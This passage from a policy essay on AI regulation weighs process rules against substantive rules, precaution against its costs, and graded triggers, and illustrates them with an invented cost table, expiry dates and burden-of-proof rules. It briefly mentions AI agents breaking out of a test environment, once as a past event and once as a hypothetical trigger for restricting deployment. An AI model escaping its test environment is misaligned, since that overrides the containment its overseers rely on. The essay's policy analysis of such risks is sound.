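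They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly. They list 15 measures that would produce information, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

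They also warn against relying on a good record, noting that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. By the same reasoning that applies to an AI agent's clean record, nine successes could not rule out a 28% chance of disaster on each flight.

Bommasani and colleagues disagreed with Casper and colleagues less than the exchange suggests. They too wanted more transparency, an early-warning system and a blueprint for matching policy responses to possible conditions. Casper and colleagues thought these goals were too vague, and complained that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

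A better objection to process rules is that they can produce paperwork instead of evidence. A company can file a long risk assessment without running the one experiment whose results might embarrass it. Outside risk assessments also cost more than filling in a registration form, which would burden smaller developers most. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if the information later leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found it persuasive. This answer is convincing for incident reports but weaker for outside assessments, which will reveal little unless the assessors have enough access and independence.

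The following year, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on evidence other than observed harm. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They recommended simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. Their strongest example is climate change, because oil companies' researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately decades ago while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty.

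They also argued that delay can make a danger harder to fix. The internet's designers built its early networks for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had known for years about the kinds of weaknesses it exploited, but by then the basic design was hard to change.

The comparison with nuclear weapons overstates the reliability of AI forecasting, since physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI model will behave. Climate models are a fairer comparison because later measurements could confirm or refute them. The historical cases are also a biased sample, because tobacco, oil and insecure networks all turned out to be dangerous. A fair sample would include false alarms. The principle is still sound, because a test in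 which a model completes a cyberattack is evidence of what it can do, even if nobody has been attacked yet.

### For and against precaution

Some legal scholars think the size of the possible disaster is reason enough to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but think it is generally agreed to be above zero. They argue that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

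A tiny chance of an almost unlimited loss is a good argument for doing something. It is much less useful for choosing what to do, because it would justify almost any measure, including contradictory ones. One person could demand a ban on advanced AI because it might destroy humanity, and another could demand faster development because AI might prevent a pandemic that would destroy humanity. To choose between these demands, somebody has to compare the probabilities, at least roughly.

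The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made a broader version of this point, arguing that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because restrictions create risks of their own. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the principle can distort priorities, protect established companies and stifle innovation. The paper recommends regulating specific applications case by case.

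The warning about costs is right, which is why the formula includes *C*. Case-by-case regulation would also suit a product like the blood-thinner chatbot, but it would miss dangers that arise before a model has any application, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The risks on both sides are also not necessarily equal, since a two-week delay in releasing a chatbot is usually much easier to recover from than a new pathogen.

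### Graded triggers

If each measure has its own threshold, a law should contain several triggers instead of one. Suppose an AI model might cause a $100 billion disaster, and the regulator can choose from the three measures in the table, whose costs and effects are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Chance of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | $2 million | 5% | 0.04% |
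| A temporary limit on access or abilities | $50 million | 50% | 0.11% |
| Withdrawal | $5 billion | 90% | 12% |

The last column compares each measure with the next lightest. Withdrawal costs $4.95 billion more than the temporary limit and prevents another 40% of the harm, or $40 billion, so it becomes the better choice when the risk of harm reaches about 12%. Compared with doing nothing, it would be worthwhile from 5.6%. A regulator that could only withdraw the model would therefore do nothing at a 5% risk and withdraw it at 6%, although a temporary limit would be better in both cases.

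Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster precisely enough to distinguish 0.04% from 0.11%, so a law should not use such figures directly. Legislators could instead tie each measure to something observable. The law might require tests and incident reports for any highly capable model. It might limit a model's deployment if the model helped novices plan a biological attack in a test, or if agents escaped their test environment. Companies will aim to stay just below any such threshold, so a regulator needs some freedom to act on dangers the law does not list.

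The middle stage should have an expiry date. Officials seldom get into trouble for leaving a restriction in place, while a mistaken release could end their careers, so restrictions without an expiry date tend to stay. The FRONTIER Act requires fresh findings for each 90-day renewal, which is a good model for dangers that testers can examine quickly. Ninety days would be far too short for diffuse harm, because a study of loneliness or suicidal thoughts may need a year or more. The length of a restriction should match the time needed to study the harm, and the regulator should have to say in advance which results would end it.

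Expiry dates also give companies a reason to delay. A developer that expects a limit to lapse after 90 days can gain by waiting until day 89 to supply its data. The law could pause the 90-day period while a request for data is overdue.

Withdrawal should require strong evidence, because it costs the most and may do permanent damage to a business. But the evidence only has to show that the risk is above the threshold, so strong evidence of a 15% chance of disaster should be enough.

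A regulator that wants to limit a deployment or have it withdrawn should normally bear the burden of proof, since no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe for every use. The burden should move to the developer if it withholds relevant data. Similarly, when a party destroys evidence in bad faith, an American judge may let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. This reasoning applies well to AI, because a company with reassuring results has every reason to show them to a regulator that is about to restrict its product.

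A company may have honest reasons to keep data secret, such as protecting users' privacy or avoiding the publication of instructions for a weapon. The burden should therefore shift only if the company refuses to show the data to the regulator in confidence, not merely because it keeps them from the public. Unless the law also requires developers to run the important tests, this rule would punish a developer that looked for a danger and hid what it found, but not one that deliberately avoided looking.
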